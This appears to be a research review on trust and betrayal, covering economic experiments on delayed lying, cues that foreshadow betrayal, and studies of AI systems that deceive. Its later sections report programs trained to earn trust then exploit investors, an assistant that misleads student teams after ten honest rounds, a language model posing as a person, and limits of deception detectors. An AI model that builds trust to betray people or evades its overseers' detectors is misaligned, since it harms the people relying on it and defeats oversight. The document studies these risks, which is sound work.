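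In an ordinary round, the receiver earned 100 × (1 − error²) points and a human sender earned 100 × error², where error is the distance between the receiver's answer and the correct number. A receiver who answered 0.9 to the message "1" earned 99 points if the message was true and 19 if it was a lie. In the key round, the same answer earned 495 or 95 points, and the sender got the remaining 5 or 405. A receiver who ignored the message and answered 0.5 was guaranteed 75 points in an ordinary round and 375 in the key round.

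In a standard session, ten receivers faced eight human senders and two computer programs that always told the truth. They played five games, in new random pairs each time. Receivers knew that one sender in five was a machine, that round five counted more, and that human senders lied in half their rounds on average. The software enforced this average by giving each human sender a quota of nine, ten or eleven lies per game, so senders could choose when to lie but not how often. The receivers' instructions didn't mention that human senders gained when receivers made mistakes.

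The deceptive tactic is to tell the truth in every round before the key round and lie in the key round.

### Why the tactic should be rare

A single lie proves that the sender is human. After that, if both players calculate fully, the sender lies at random and the receiver answers 0.5 for the rest of the game. In the sequential equilibrium, senders randomize the timing of their first lie, and 14% of them wait for the key round. They expect about 238 points from the first five rounds, whichever of those rounds they choose for the first lie. They would get 225 if everybody knew they were human, so the chance of passing for a machine gains them only about 13 points against receivers who anticipate the betrayal.

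The tactic would stop working if too many senders used it. Of 100 senders, 20 are machines and 80 are human. If more than 20 humans saved their first lie for round five, a message that followed four truths would be false more often than true. Receivers would disbelieve it, and those senders would do better to tell the truth. So at most a quarter of human senders can use the tactic in equilibrium, however much round five counts. Receivers should put the chance of a lie at 39% in round one, lower it to 8% by round four as the truths accumulate, and then raise it to 35% in round five.

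### What people did

Human senders in the standard sessions used the deceptive tactic in 28% of their games, twice the predicted rate. Lying at random half the time would have produced the same pattern in only 3% of games, so most of these senders had probably planned it. Senders who used the tactic earned 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier, although the two figures should be equal in equilibrium.

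In the 500 standard games, receivers met a machine 100 times and a sender using the tactic about 112 times. A receiver who had heard four truths was therefore slightly more likely to hear a lie than another truth in round five. Yet the average receiver put the chance of a lie at about 29%, almost the same as the estimate for round four.

Individual receivers reacted very differently. Of those who had heard four truths, 57% moved steadily closer to the sender's messages through the fifth round, the key one. Another 24% also grew more trusting for four rounds but turned cautious in the fifth. The rest followed neither pattern. Over the five rounds, the trusting group earned 615 points on average and the cautious group 695. A receiver who ignored every message and always answered 0.5 would have earned 675, more than the trusting group's average but less than the cautious group's.

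### How four truths can mislead

Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by coarse reasoning, in which a player expects the other to cheat at the same average rate in every round, whatever the stake or history. A receiver who reasons this way knows that human senders lie half the time on average and assumes that they are just as likely to lie in round five.

In the earlier example of 100 senders, the coarse receiver expects half of the 80 humans to lie in round one, half of the remaining 40 in round two, and so on, which leaves 5 humans with a clean record after four rounds. All 20 machines also have a clean record, so the receiver puts the chance of facing a machine at 20/25, or 80%. The receiver expects a human to lie half the time, so the chance of a lie in round five seems to the receiver to be only 10%.

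Now suppose that 20 of the humans plan to use the deceptive tactic and the other 60 lie at random. After four truths, 20 machines, 20 planners and about 4 random liars remain. All the planners and half of the random liars will lie in round five. That makes about 22 lies from 44 senders, so the true chance of a lie is 50%.

| Round, after hearing only truths | Coarse receiver's estimate that the sender is a machine | Coarse receiver's estimate of a lie | True chance of a lie |
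|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 21% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 14% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 8% |
| 5 | 80% | 10% | 50% |

The coarse receiver is too suspicious for four rounds and then far too trusting. Four truthful rounds are good evidence that the sender isn't a random liar, but they don't rule out a planner, who would have told the truth in those rounds anyway. A coarse receiver expects to earn 455 points in the key round but earns 295 on average, 80 fewer than a receiver who answers 0.5. The observed gap between trusting and cautious receivers was also almost exactly 80 points.

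Against a coarse receiver, a sender who tells the truth for four rounds and lies in the fifth would earn 441 points, 36 from the first four rounds and 405 from the fifth. A sender who lies in round one and at random afterwards would earn only 236, with 111 from the first four rounds and 125 from the fifth. If one receiver in four sees through the tactic of delaying the lie, it still earns 371 points, close to the 361 that senders made in the laboratory.

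### An equilibrium with correct averages

*Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026) sets out the general theory. Each player sorts situations into groups, learns only how others behave on average within each group, and acts as if that average applied to every situation in it. In equilibrium, the averages must be correct, with common situations counting for more than rare ones. A coarse receiver therefore knows how often people lie overall and misjudges only when they are likely to do it.

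Jehiel gives three reasons why people might think this way. They may have access only to averages, they may not notice some differences between situations, or they may group situations together to make learning easier. Coarse reasoning resembles what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's conduct by their character and pay too little attention to their circumstances. A coarse receiver takes four truths as a sign of an honest character and overlooks that a dishonest sender had good reason to tell the truth in those rounds.

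*Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005) illustrates the mistake with the Grimms' tale of the wolf and the seven kids. The kids turn the wolf away first because of his rough voice and then because of his black feet. This reveals their test, and he comes back with a soft voice and a white paw. These signs would normally point to their mother, but not once the wolf knows the kids are looking for them. *A Theory of Deception*, also by Ettinger and Jehiel, applies the same idea to bargaining. In Jehiel's summary, a house seller admits to small faults in the heating so that the buyer will believe the next claim, that somebody else wants the house.

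To fit the experiment, Ettinger and Jehiel assume that a quarter of senders and a quarter of receivers calculate fully and the rest reason coarsely. Coarse senders don't see that a message affects later trust, so they lie at random. Receivers who calculate fully imitate the coarse ones for four rounds, to avoid warning the sender, and then answer 0.5. The predicted frequency of the tactic is about 27%, made up of the 25% of senders who calculate fully and the 1 in 32 coarse senders who produce it by luck.

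This matches the senders' 28%, but that proves little because Ettinger and Jehiel chose the share of a quarter to match it. The same share also fits the 24% of receivers who turned cautious, which is stronger evidence. But a statistical analysis of receivers' individual answers classed only 58% of them as coarse, or 55% when it allowed for a third group who always doubted both human and machine senders. Three-quarters is probably too high an estimate of the coarse share among receivers.

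### What changed when the game changed

The two theories make different predictions about other versions of the game. In the sequential equilibrium, the tactic becomes rarer when there are fewer machines to imitate and more common when the key round counts for more. With coarse reasoning, its frequency stays at about 27% in every version.

| Version | Tactic predicted by sequential equilibrium | Tactic observed | Points from the tactic | Points from other strategies | Receivers who turned cautious |
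|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14% | 28% | 361 | 292 | 24% |
| One sender in ten is a machine | 8% | 25% | 355 | 297 | 25% |
| Key round counts ten times as much | 18% | 19% | 675 | 403 | 30% |
| No quota of lies (points from the last two games) | 14% | 28% | 336 | 280 | 24% |
| Receivers know the senders' payoffs | 14% | 19% | 317 | 290 | 25% |
| Game ends after the key round | 14% | 5% | 353 | 316 | 18% |

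Halving the number of machines gives the clearest evidence for coarse reasoning. Under the sequential equilibrium, the tactic should have become almost half as common, but its frequency hardly changed.

The version with a heavier key round is harder to interpret. The observed 19% is close to the sequential equilibrium prediction, but the tactic earned far more than other strategies, which can't happen in that equilibrium. Coarse reasoning explains the profit but not why the tactic became less common. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that the heavier round caught receivers' attention and that senders expected this. If so, senders greatly overestimated how careful receivers would be, since most senders passed up about 270 points by not using the tactic.

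When the game ended after round five, the tactic's frequency fell to 5%, close to what random lying would produce. Neither theory explains this drop. In the sequential equilibrium, the later rounds make no difference to the first five, and with coarse reasoning the tactic remains worthwhile. The lack of a quota of lies in this version can't be the reason, because the tactic was as common as ever in twenty-round games without a quota. Ettinger and Jehiel admit that they have no good explanation, but speculate that senders are less inclined to expect naive receivers when the key round is also the last. Whatever the reason, the 28% may not carry over to relationships that end with the large stake.

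In another version, receivers also reported how likely they thought it was that they were facing a machine. Those who grew steadily more trusting raised this estimate about as much after hearing the truth in round five as in round four. Those who turned cautious barely changed their estimate after hearing the truth in round four but raised it sharply in round five, when someone planning to betray them would have lied. This is good evidence that the cautious receivers understood the tactic and weren't just nervous about a large stake.

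Ettinger and Jehiel also considered a theory in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason about each other. It too predicts planners and coarse receivers. But it also predicts that some receivers will put the chance of a lie in round five at 80% and that some senders will stay truthful through the key round to outwit them, and almost nobody did either.

### When receivers know what the sender wants

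In four sessions, the experimenters read the instructions aloud, so everyone heard that human senders gained from receivers' mistakes. This didn't protect receivers in the first two games, when the tactic earned senders 375 and 386 points, compared with 298 and 257 for other strategies. From the third game on, it earned no more than the others, although senders still used it about a fifth of the time.

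Being deceived while knowing the sender's motive seems to have made the difference. The table shows how receivers behaved in the last two games, depending on whether an earlier partner had used the tactic on them.

| | Never met the tactic before | Met it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Motives unknown | 74% trusting, 3% cautious | 48% trusting, 30% cautious |
| Motives known | 42% trusting, 17% cautious | 13% trusting, 60% cautious |

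Because the pairs were random, chance largely decided who had met the tactic, so the two columns should contain similar kinds of people. Each kind of knowledge helped somewhat, and the two together made most receivers careful, though the groups are small, with only 44 receivers in the sessions where motives were known. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that a betrayal is easier to understand when you know what the other person wanted.

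In the standard sessions, where receivers had to guess at motives, 56% of receivers grew steadily more trusting in the first two games, and the same share did in the fifth. Some receivers learned from being deceived, but too few to change the overall figure. Ettinger and Jehiel argue that deception would remain a practical problem even if everyone eventually learned, because newcomers keep replacing experienced people.

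### What the experiment makes easy

The most serious doubt concerns the instructions, which told receivers that human senders lie half the time. That is exactly the average that a coarse reasoner uses, and receivers without it might have thought harder about when a liar would lie. Even in the sessions without a quota, the experimenters announced the past rate of lying before every game except the first. Jehiel describes an earlier experiment that gives some reassurance, in which people played two different games and received feedback on how others had behaved. Some who had only raw, hard-to-process records still relied on averages across both games. But Jehiel calls the experimental testing of the theory "still in its infancy".

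The quota seems to have mattered little. Senders with a quota had to tell about ten lies, which removed any moral reluctance to lie, but senders without one still lied in 46% of rounds and used the tactic just as often. The game itself may encourage lying, because one player's loss is always the other's gain.

Participants earned only €15.45 on average, and a receiver with more to lose might think more carefully. Making the key round count ten times instead of five increased the share of cautious receivers, but only from 24% to 30%. Two-fifths of the participants studied economics, so the group may also have been more used to strategic problems than most people.

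In some ways receivers had an easier task than investors usually do. They knew which round mattered most, they discovered every lie immediately, and a single lie proved that a sender was human. Most still failed to see that the large stake could be the sender's reason for having told the truth.

### From a key round to a probation period

Jehiel extends the theory to an employer who must decide how much freedom to give a new employee. After a probation period, the employer can leave the employee alone or supervise closely, which guarantees full effort but costs money. Every employee prefers to slack when unsupervised. An employer who reasoned fully would therefore supervise regardless of what happened during probation.

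A coarse employer knows only how much effort patient and impatient employees make on average over their whole employment. Suppose probation lasts 10 weeks and the job another 90, half of all employees are patient, and supervision costs half the value of full effort. In Jehiel's equilibrium, impatient employees slack throughout probation. The employer then supervises them, so they work for 90 weeks out of 100. Patient employees slack for five weeks of probation and work for the other five. The employer then leaves them unsupervised and they slack for the remaining 90 weeks, so they work only 5% of the time.

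The employer knows these averages and compares them with the employee's probation record. Someone who worked five weeks out of ten seems 96% likely to be impatient, because on average patient employees hardly ever work. The employer therefore expects 87% of full effort without supervision, but the employee makes no effort.

This is a theoretical illustration. A real employer would probably notice that the impatient employees worked hard only under supervision, but someone who saw only pooled records of supervised and unsupervised work could not.

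## Which cues let people see a betrayal coming?

In the key-round experiment, the clearest warning was the size of the stake, and most receivers failed to allow for it. People also look for warnings in the trustee's past conduct, promises, manner, wording and face. Such a cue protects an investor only if it helps predict what the trustee will do next, the investor uses it, and a strategic trustee can't easily fake it. Many cues fail at least one of these tests. For example, people rely heavily on faces, which reveal very little about who will return money.

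The trustee's last action is the most informative of these cues, but it is much less useful once the trustee no longer needs a good record.

### A past action against a promise

Bracht and Feltovich (2009), in *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you*, compared trustees' promises with their past actions. An investor could keep 2 points or hand them to the trustee, who then either split the proceeds, so that each player earned 4, or kept all 8. Investors therefore earned more on average by trusting if trustees split the proceeds more than half the time.

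The 240 participants changed partners every round. They played five rounds without any information about each other, then ten more under one of four rules. Under two of the rules, the trustee began each round by sending a message about which choice to expect, usually "Keep" or "Split". Under two of the rules, the investor saw what the trustee had done the last time anyone had trusted them.

| What investors received in the last ten rounds | Investors who trusted | Trustees who honoured trust |
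|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 41% |
| A message | 41% | 40% |
| The trustee's last action | 63% | 82% |
| Both | 71% | 88% |

In Bracht and Feltovich's experiment, showing investors one of the trustee's past actions doubled how often trustees honoured trust, while a message from the trustee made almost no difference. Duffy and colleagues found that such a short record raised trust only among people who had already played without one. Everyone in Bracht and Feltovich's experiment had, which may be why the record worked so well.

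Investors relied heavily on the trustee's last action. They trusted 83% of the time after seeing that the trustee had split, and 18% of the time after seeing that the trustee had kept everything. The last action did help predict the next one, since trustees who had split honoured trust 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had kept everything. But investors may have been too harsh on trustees who had kept everything, because trusting them roughly broke even.

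In the last round, whose outcome no later investor would see, trustees honoured trust less often, at about the same rate as in the groups without records. Investors also trusted much less in that round, so many of them understood that a good record had become a less reliable guide to what the trustee would do. In earlier rounds, a trustee's most recent action, if good, had been informative partly because the trustee still had a reason to repeat it.

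A strategic trustee can fake a good record, but only by honouring trust, which means giving up 4 points each time. Before the end of the game, doing so raises the trustee's expected total. A trustee who betrays now and again at the next opportunity expects about 9.4 points, made up of 8 now and 1.4 from an 18% chance of being trusted in the next round. A trustee who honours trust now and betrays in the next round expects about 10.6 points, made up of 4 now and 6.6 from an 83% chance of being trusted again.

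Players can send false messages without penalty, so investors have good reason to ignore them. Investors who received a "Split" message still trusted slightly more in early rounds, but the effect faded. However, these messages were anonymous and had almost no content. Bracht and Feltovich note that in other experiments people cooperate more when they can write freely, and most of all when they talk face to face. The promises that restored trust in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment were more explicit, but they were scripted, so they don't show whether people who make promises are more honest.

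A text-based AI can make any promise a person can and, like a person, gives up nothing by making one. It also leaves a record of its actions if somebody logs them.

### What people learn from a short conversation

Investors who have no record of a stranger's past play have to judge the stranger by other means. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined six studies with about 700 participants in total. Participants talked for 10 to 30 minutes in groups of two to four, then played a prisoners' dilemma and predicted each other's choices. They knew during the conversation that they would play the game, so anyone planning to defect had a reason to seem cooperative.

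People predicted their partners' choices better than chance. The odds that a player would predict cooperation were 2.19 times as high for a partner who cooperated as for one who defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). If players expected cooperation from 60% of defectors, for example, this ratio implies that they would expect it from about 77% of cooperators. They would therefore trust most defectors, and Sparks and colleagues did find that people expected more cooperation than they got.

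Accuracy varied considerably between studies. In one of the three new experiments the odds ratio was 0.90, which means no accuracy, and in another it was 4.0. The experiment with no accuracy had the largest groups, so people may need a reasonable amount of time with each person to judge them accurately, but it also differed from the others in several small ways. All these estimates exclude players who openly said they would defect. Their partners believed them, so including them would have made people look more accurate.

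These studies provide the best evidence that people can detect someone who plans to defect and has a reason to hide it. But nobody in them had spent many rounds building trust. A person who decides to defect after half an hour of talk is under less pressure to appear trustworthy, and has had less practice at it, than a trustee who has behaved well for months.

It is also unclear which cues reveal defectors. The participants could see faces and gestures, hear voices and discuss the game, and the six studies don't separate the effects of these cues. In a conversation with a text-based AI, people would have only the words.

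### How allies write before they attack

The board game Diplomacy lets researchers study words alone. Seven players, each commanding a European power, compete for territory. They negotiate in private, then submit their moves at the same time. There are no dice, and a player often needs another's support to win a battle. Support is an explicit order, so the orders show who helped whom and when the help stopped.

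Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, studied 145,000 messages from 249 online games. They counted two players as friends if each had supported the other and the friendship had lasted at least three seasons, the game's unit of time. A friendship ended in betrayal if at least two hostile acts followed, such as invading the friend's territory. The betrayer was the player who committed the first. The researchers matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length at a similar stage of the game. They compared only messages sent before the last act of support, while the two players still seemed to be on good terms.

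Future betrayers expressed more positive sentiment than their victims, and more than comparable players in lasting friendships. Niculae and colleagues speculate that the betrayers were overcompensating. Victims used more words about future plans, such as "next" and "thereafter", than betrayers did, perhaps because the betrayers knew the friendship would end. Betrayers also seemed slightly more polite than their victims, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

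A statistical model that combined such features correctly classified seasons as coming from a doomed or a lasting friendship 57% of the time. Always predicting a lasting friendship would have been right 52% of the time, so the wording added very little. Niculae and colleagues found that 23% of friendships with ten or more seasons of support ended in betrayal. If the model is about equally accurate for both kinds of friendship, a prediction of betrayal should raise a player's estimate of the risk from 23% to only about 28%.

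A long record of support was also somewhat reassuring. Friendships that had lasted only two seasons ended 35% of the time, while almost a quarter of long friendships ended in betrayal.

Niculae and colleagues also tried to predict when a betrayal would come by training a model on friendships that ended in betrayal to pick out the season just before the last friendly act. As that moment approached, betrayers became more positive but less polite, while victims became more polite, made more requests and talked more about plans. A partner's politeness is hard to interpret, because betrayers were if anything more polite than their victims over the whole friendship but less polite just before the attack.

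This model did only slightly better than raising the alarm in every season. Its F1 score was 0.31, compared with about 0.25 for constant alarms. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model catches more betrayals and raises fewer false alarms. Still, 39% of the model's false alarms were near misses, coming within two seasons of the last friendly act.

The victims did no better than chance at foreseeing betrayal, but this follows from how Niculae and colleagues chose their cases. A player who saw an attack coming would have stopped supporting the other player or attacked first, and so would not have appeared in the data as a victim. The study therefore can't measure how often Diplomacy players foresee a betrayal, but it does show that the victims overlooked faint signs in messages they had read.

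A betrayer who knew about these signs could easily hide them by discussing next year's campaign and toning down the compliments. Niculae and colleagues don't expect anybody to detect betrayal from language with high accuracy, because a reliable method would let people avoid betrayals altogether.

### Rare lies and misleading truths

The orders in a Diplomacy game show betrayals but not which messages were lies. Peskov and colleagues (2020) collected games in which the players themselves labelled the lies. *PU-Lie* (2025) uses this collection to develop a lie detector. It reports that the collection contains more than 17,000 messages, of which only about 4.5% are lies.

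When lies are this rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. If 45 of 1,000 messages are lies, a detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of true messages will flag 36 lies and about 96 true messages. Only 27% of its warnings are correct, so a player who reacted to every warning would spoil many good alliances. A detector that never flagged anything would be right 95.5% of the time but would catch no lies.

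Context can help reveal a lie. *PU-Lie* points to the balance of power between two players and the phase of the game, which text-only detectors often overlook. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses counterfactual reinforcement learning to estimate how the game would go if a player accepted an offer. In one example, Russia offers to withdraw its units if the other player leaves Serbia first. This method identified the offer as a lie, while a language model used for comparison did not. The message's tone isn't suspicious, but its terms require the victim to give up ground before Russia does anything. One example can't show how often the method works, but a liar would find an offer's terms harder to disguise than its tone, because the lie works only if the victim acts on those terms.

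A perfect lie detector would still miss some deception, because people can mislead each other with the truth. A used-car dealer who earns most from a cheap car might admit that it is bad and recommend a more expensive one, hoping that the customer will suspect a trick and buy the cheap one. *Who's the deceiver?* (Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini, 2024) reports an experiment that tested for this by having senders play two versions of a game. In one, the sender told a receiver which of two options paid the receiver more, and the receiver chose. In the other, the message determined the payments, so the sender couldn't gain by expecting disbelief.

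Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues concluded from the two messages and the senders' stated expectations that 62.5% of senders had meant to deceive. An older method, which uses only one message and the stated expectations, put the figure at 49.1%. About a quarter of the senders who counted as honest under the older method may have been telling the truth in order to mislead. Yet only about 9% of receivers said they had ignored the message when choosing. Ettinger and Jehiel's planners told the truth to build a reputation, which these senders couldn't do in a one-round game, but in both cases a true message is weak evidence of good intentions.

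### Signs in text written by AI

The signs from Diplomacy may not carry over to language models, which learn to be positive and polite with everybody. Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) looked for signs in the models' own text in *RogueAI*. Players question two chatbots about a fictional incident, such as an offensive message sent from a festival's email account. They know that exactly one chatbot has permission to lie, and they must decide which one to shut off. They can ask each chatbot up to four questions, and neither chatbot sees the other's answers.

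In 415 completed games, all in Italian, players chose correctly 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The deceptive chatbot's answers tended to be shorter, more hedged and less helpful. A simple rule based on the text would have been right 75.6% of the time, so most players didn't use these cues.

The 75.6% probably overstates how well the rule would work on a real deceptive system. Players could compare two chatbots answering questions about the same events, whereas an overseer often has only one system to judge. The deceiver was also prompted to protect a guilty secret, and that instruction may have made its answers short and evasive. A deceptive system could presumably seem honest by writing longer and more helpful answers.

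*The Point of No Return* (2026) examined unprompted deception by language models in five situations where deceiving would help them, including a bluffing game, selling a car and negotiating a job offer. It searched each model's reasoning, the text it writes before acting, for a point at which the model became committed to deceiving. Such a point appeared in 16% to 58% of deceptive cases, depending on the model, and a similar turning point appeared in 21% to 71% of honest cases. An overseer watching for the moment of decision would therefore often find none, and finding one wouldn't by itself indicate deception.

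Detectors of this kind are hard to test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that many of the examples researchers use may not be strategic deception. For example, a model that habitually flatters people misleads them, but developers can deal with that using ordinary tools, without proving that it intends to deceive. A model that understands its situation and deceives strategically might also try to defeat the detector. Catching prompted lies is therefore only weak evidence that a detector would catch a system that had behaved well in order to betray its overseer later.

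### Faces

People rely on faces to judge trustworthiness far more than the evidence justifies. *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) combined earlier studies in two meta-analyses. Across faces, the correlation between how trustworthy people looked and how trustworthy they were was 0.14, so looks accounted for about 2% of the differences in trustworthiness. The correlation was 0.27 when the analysis measured how well individual observers did compared with chance. Observers judged aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness better than honesty or willingness to return money. Foo and colleagues conclude that accuracy this modest is unlikely to be useful in practice.

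Later evidence from trust games is even less favourable. In *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) photographed 31 trustees whose choices they had already recorded. They then showed the photographs to 131 investors, who decided whether to send each trustee 10 Swiss francs. Investors relied on the faces. In one condition, the researchers altered the photographs slightly, and the odds of trusting the same person were 2.7 times as high for the version that looked more trustworthy.

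This reliance didn't help them. Investors who saw unaltered photographs hardly placed more trust in the trustees who had returned more money. These investors earned 257 francs on average over all 31 decisions, about the same as the 260 they could have expected from choosing at random. They would have earned 310 by never trusting anybody, because the average trustee returned less than investors had sent. In a second study, 266 people earned money for accurate predictions instead, and their predictions were unrelated to what the trustees had done.

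The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. With only 31 faces, Jaeger and colleagues can rule out a strong link among these trustees, but not a correlation as small as 0.14. *Attributions of Trust and Trustworthiness* (2024), by Rick Wilson and Catherine Eckel, similarly found that people had little ability to guess from photographs how players in earlier trust games had behaved, even though they were paid for correct guesses. Wilson says in Rice University's *Can you judge trustworthiness based on looks?* that stereotypes about gender, skin colour and attractiveness influenced the guesses.

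Slepian and Ames (2016) suggest one reason why faces might help predict behavior, which is that people learn what others expect from their appearance and come to act accordingly. If so, a trustworthy face would predict good conduct only because others had treated that person as trustworthy.

Seeing a trustee's past repayments greatly reduces the influence of their face on investors but doesn't remove it. Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues (2012), in *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games*, used computer-generated faces that differed only in features a person can't easily change. When investors saw only the face, they sent 42% more to the trustworthy-looking version. When they also saw a summary of the trustee's past repayments, the difference shrank to 6%. Investors sent 67 units out of 100 to trustees with a good history and 21 to those with a bad one, a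 gap about 17 times the gap between faces.

A text-based AI has no face. If a company gives it an avatar, the company can choose the face people trust most, so even the facial features that a person can't fake wouldn't help people predict a betrayal.

### The cues compared

The correlations in the table measure how closely each cue is related to later conduct, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation). The figures for past actions and conversation are rough conversions from odds ratios, and the figure for wording is the correlation between the model's predictions and what happened. Cues with a correlation figure come first.

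| Cue | Correlation | Does it carry information? | Do people use it? | Can a strategic trustee fake it? | Would a text-based AI provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trustee's last action | About 0.4 | Yes, but much less in the last round | Yes, heavily | Yes, by paying the cost of honouring trust | Yes, if somebody logs it |
| Face-to-face conversation | About 0.2 | Some, though studies vary widely | Yes, but they expect too much cooperation | Only partly, at least in a short meeting | Only the words |
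| Wording before a betrayal | 0.14 | A little | Victims missed it | Probably, if the trustee knows the signs | Yes, but the signs may differ |
| Face | 0.14 | Very little, especially about money | Yes, heavily if they have no record | Not its basic structure, but a company can choose an avatar | No, except as an avatar |
| Short, hedged or unhelpful answers from a chatbot | Not comparable (75.6% correct when choosing between two) | Yes, when a prompt permits deception | Hardly | Probably | Yes |
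| The terms of an offer | Not available | Probably, judging by examples | Unknown | Harder than tone, because the lie depends on them | Yes, when it makes offers |
| A true statement | Not available | Less than it seems to | Yes, usually | Yes, by telling the truth in order to mislead | Yes |
| A one-word promise | Not available | Little sign of it | Slightly, in early rounds | Yes, at no cost | Yes |
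| A turning point in written reasoning | Not available | Not by itself, since honest reasoning has them too | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, if overseers can read the reasoning |

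## Can an AI system learn to win human trust and then exploit it?

An AI system can learn to win human trust and then exploit it if someone gives it a goal that rewards doing so. A program rewarded only for keeping money learned to repay human investors well at first and less later. More recently, a trained assistant misled teams of students after ten helpful rounds, and a language model posing as a person got more people to do what it asked than a human partner did. But researchers set the goal every time, so these experiments don't show whether a system would adopt such a goal on its own.

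### A trustee trained on a copy of its investors

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) had a program play the trustee in the ten-round investment game. The investors were people recruited online. They could again send up to 20 units a round, and the program returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount.

A program that learns this game by trial and error needs far more practice than volunteers could provide, so the researchers first built a simulated investor. They had 232 people play against a trustee who repaid at random, then trained a neural network on these games to predict how much a person would send next, based on the game so far.

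In the second step, the researchers froze this network and let another program play the trustee against it. That program learned by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and gradually favouring those that brought more reward. Its reward in each round was the number of units it kept, and the researchers didn't tell it to build trust or betray anyone. They trained another version to end the game with equal earnings for both players. Then 209 new people played against the profit-seeking program and 155 against the fairness-seeking one.

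The profit-seeking program made large repayments at first, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It returned an especially large share to cautious investors, up to 75% of the tripled amount when someone sent only about 4 of their 20 units in an early round.

One round shows why this is profitable. An investor sends 4 units, which triple to 12 in the trustee's hands. The trustee keeps 3 units if it returns 75% and 9 if it returns 25%, so being generous costs it 6 units. If it returns only 25% from then on, it keeps 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 units for each extra unit the investor sends, and it recovers the 6 units once the investor has sent about 2.7 extra units in total. If the investor sends 8 units instead of 4 in the next round alone, the trustee gains 9 extra units, more than the 6 it gave up.

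When the investor already sends all 20 units, the same generosity costs the trustee 30 units and can't raise the transfer any further. To break even, it would have to keep later transfers more than 13 units higher in total than they would otherwise have been. Building trust therefore costs the trustee least while the investor is risking little, which is also why the enemy in Sobel's model tells the truth when the stakes are small.

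Dezfouli and colleagues found that the profit-seeking program earned significantly more than the random trustee. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of early generosity, because a random trustee gives back half of what it receives on average. A program that kept a larger share would also have earned more, as long as investors kept sending money. Better evidence is that the program could have learned any pattern of repayment, and it learned to be generous early. It was trained only against simulated investors but did almost as well against real ones.

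The fairness-seeking program also repaid cautious investors generously at first. If an investor sends 10 units and gets back a third of the 30, both players end the round with 20. But if the investor sends fewer than 5, the investor is ahead even when the trustee keeps everything, so the program can equalize earnings only by first getting the investor to send more. An investor who sent 4 units and got a generous repayment couldn't have told from that alone which program they were facing.

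The stakes were tiny. Participants received $0.40 plus a cent for each unit, so somebody who never trusted the program took home $2.40. People might watch a trustee more closely if their savings were at risk. But the first step of the method needs only records of ordinary play, and somebody who wanted to exploit people in a more valuable setting might already have such records.

### An assistant that misleads its team

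*Learning to Lie* (2025), by Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, studies trust in advice rather than trust with money. Seventy-five students played a trivia game in 25 teams of three, each with an AI assistant as a fourth member. In each of 25 rounds, the students answered a question individually, saw the assistant's answer and discussed it. Each student then divided influence points among the four members. The team scored the points given to members with the right answer, so its score depended on trusting the right members. Everyone then learned the correct answer.

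For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time and made no attempt to mislead. From round eleven, it tried to lower the team's score without the students' knowledge. Before each answer, it used a model of how the team's trust responded to successes and failures to decide whether lying now was worth the later loss of trust. It lied only in rounds when at least one of the three students was wrong.

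Twelve teams faced an assistant whose model of trust came from psychological theory, and 13 faced one whose model was a neural network fitted to data from the game. The neural-network assistant reduced scores significantly compared with the honest rounds (p < 0.01). The theory-based assistant's effect could be due to chance (p = 0.12), although Musaffar and colleagues describe both attacks as effective.

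No team played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant, so tiredness or a change in the difficulty of the questions, which the students chose themselves, could explain part of the fall in scores. But those explanations would apply to both groups of teams, and the fitted model did significantly more damage than the theoretical one (p < 0.05). As in the investment game, learning from real people's choices seems to help a deceiver.

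The students did notice something was wrong. Under the more damaging attack, they gave steadily fewer points to the assistant's answers, but only after losing points by trusting it. They also failed to learn which of their human teammates was the most reliable. The teams found out immediately after every round whether the assistant had been right, an advantage that people taking advice often lack. A doctor or an investor might wait months to find out. Musaffar and colleagues note that their attack also depends on quick feedback, so it might not work in such settings.

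The experimenters decided that there would be ten honest rounds, so the experiment tests how well a program can exploit trust it has been given time to earn. Of its truthful answers, the program chose only those it mixed in after round ten to slow the loss of trust.

### A week of messages

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting scams, in which people lose their savings rather than the points or cents at stake in these games. The scammer befriends a stranger online, writes to them for weeks or months, and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment platform. The last stage resembles the investment game. Victims first see small profits and can often withdraw real money, which makes the platform look honest. The scammers then press for much larger sums and block withdrawals.

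Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, most of whom had been trafficked. In one division with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding and befriending victims, mostly by following scripts in text chats. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for tasks such as translating messages and drafting replies. None of the insiders reported that an AI had run the whole trust-building stage alone, so the researchers tested whether one could.

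The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would exchange messages with two partners for seven days. One partner was a person and the other was a language model instructed to pass as one. Participants were to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each. Both partners followed a similar plan for building rapport, kept the conversation platonic, and asked the participant to install a harmless app on the last day.

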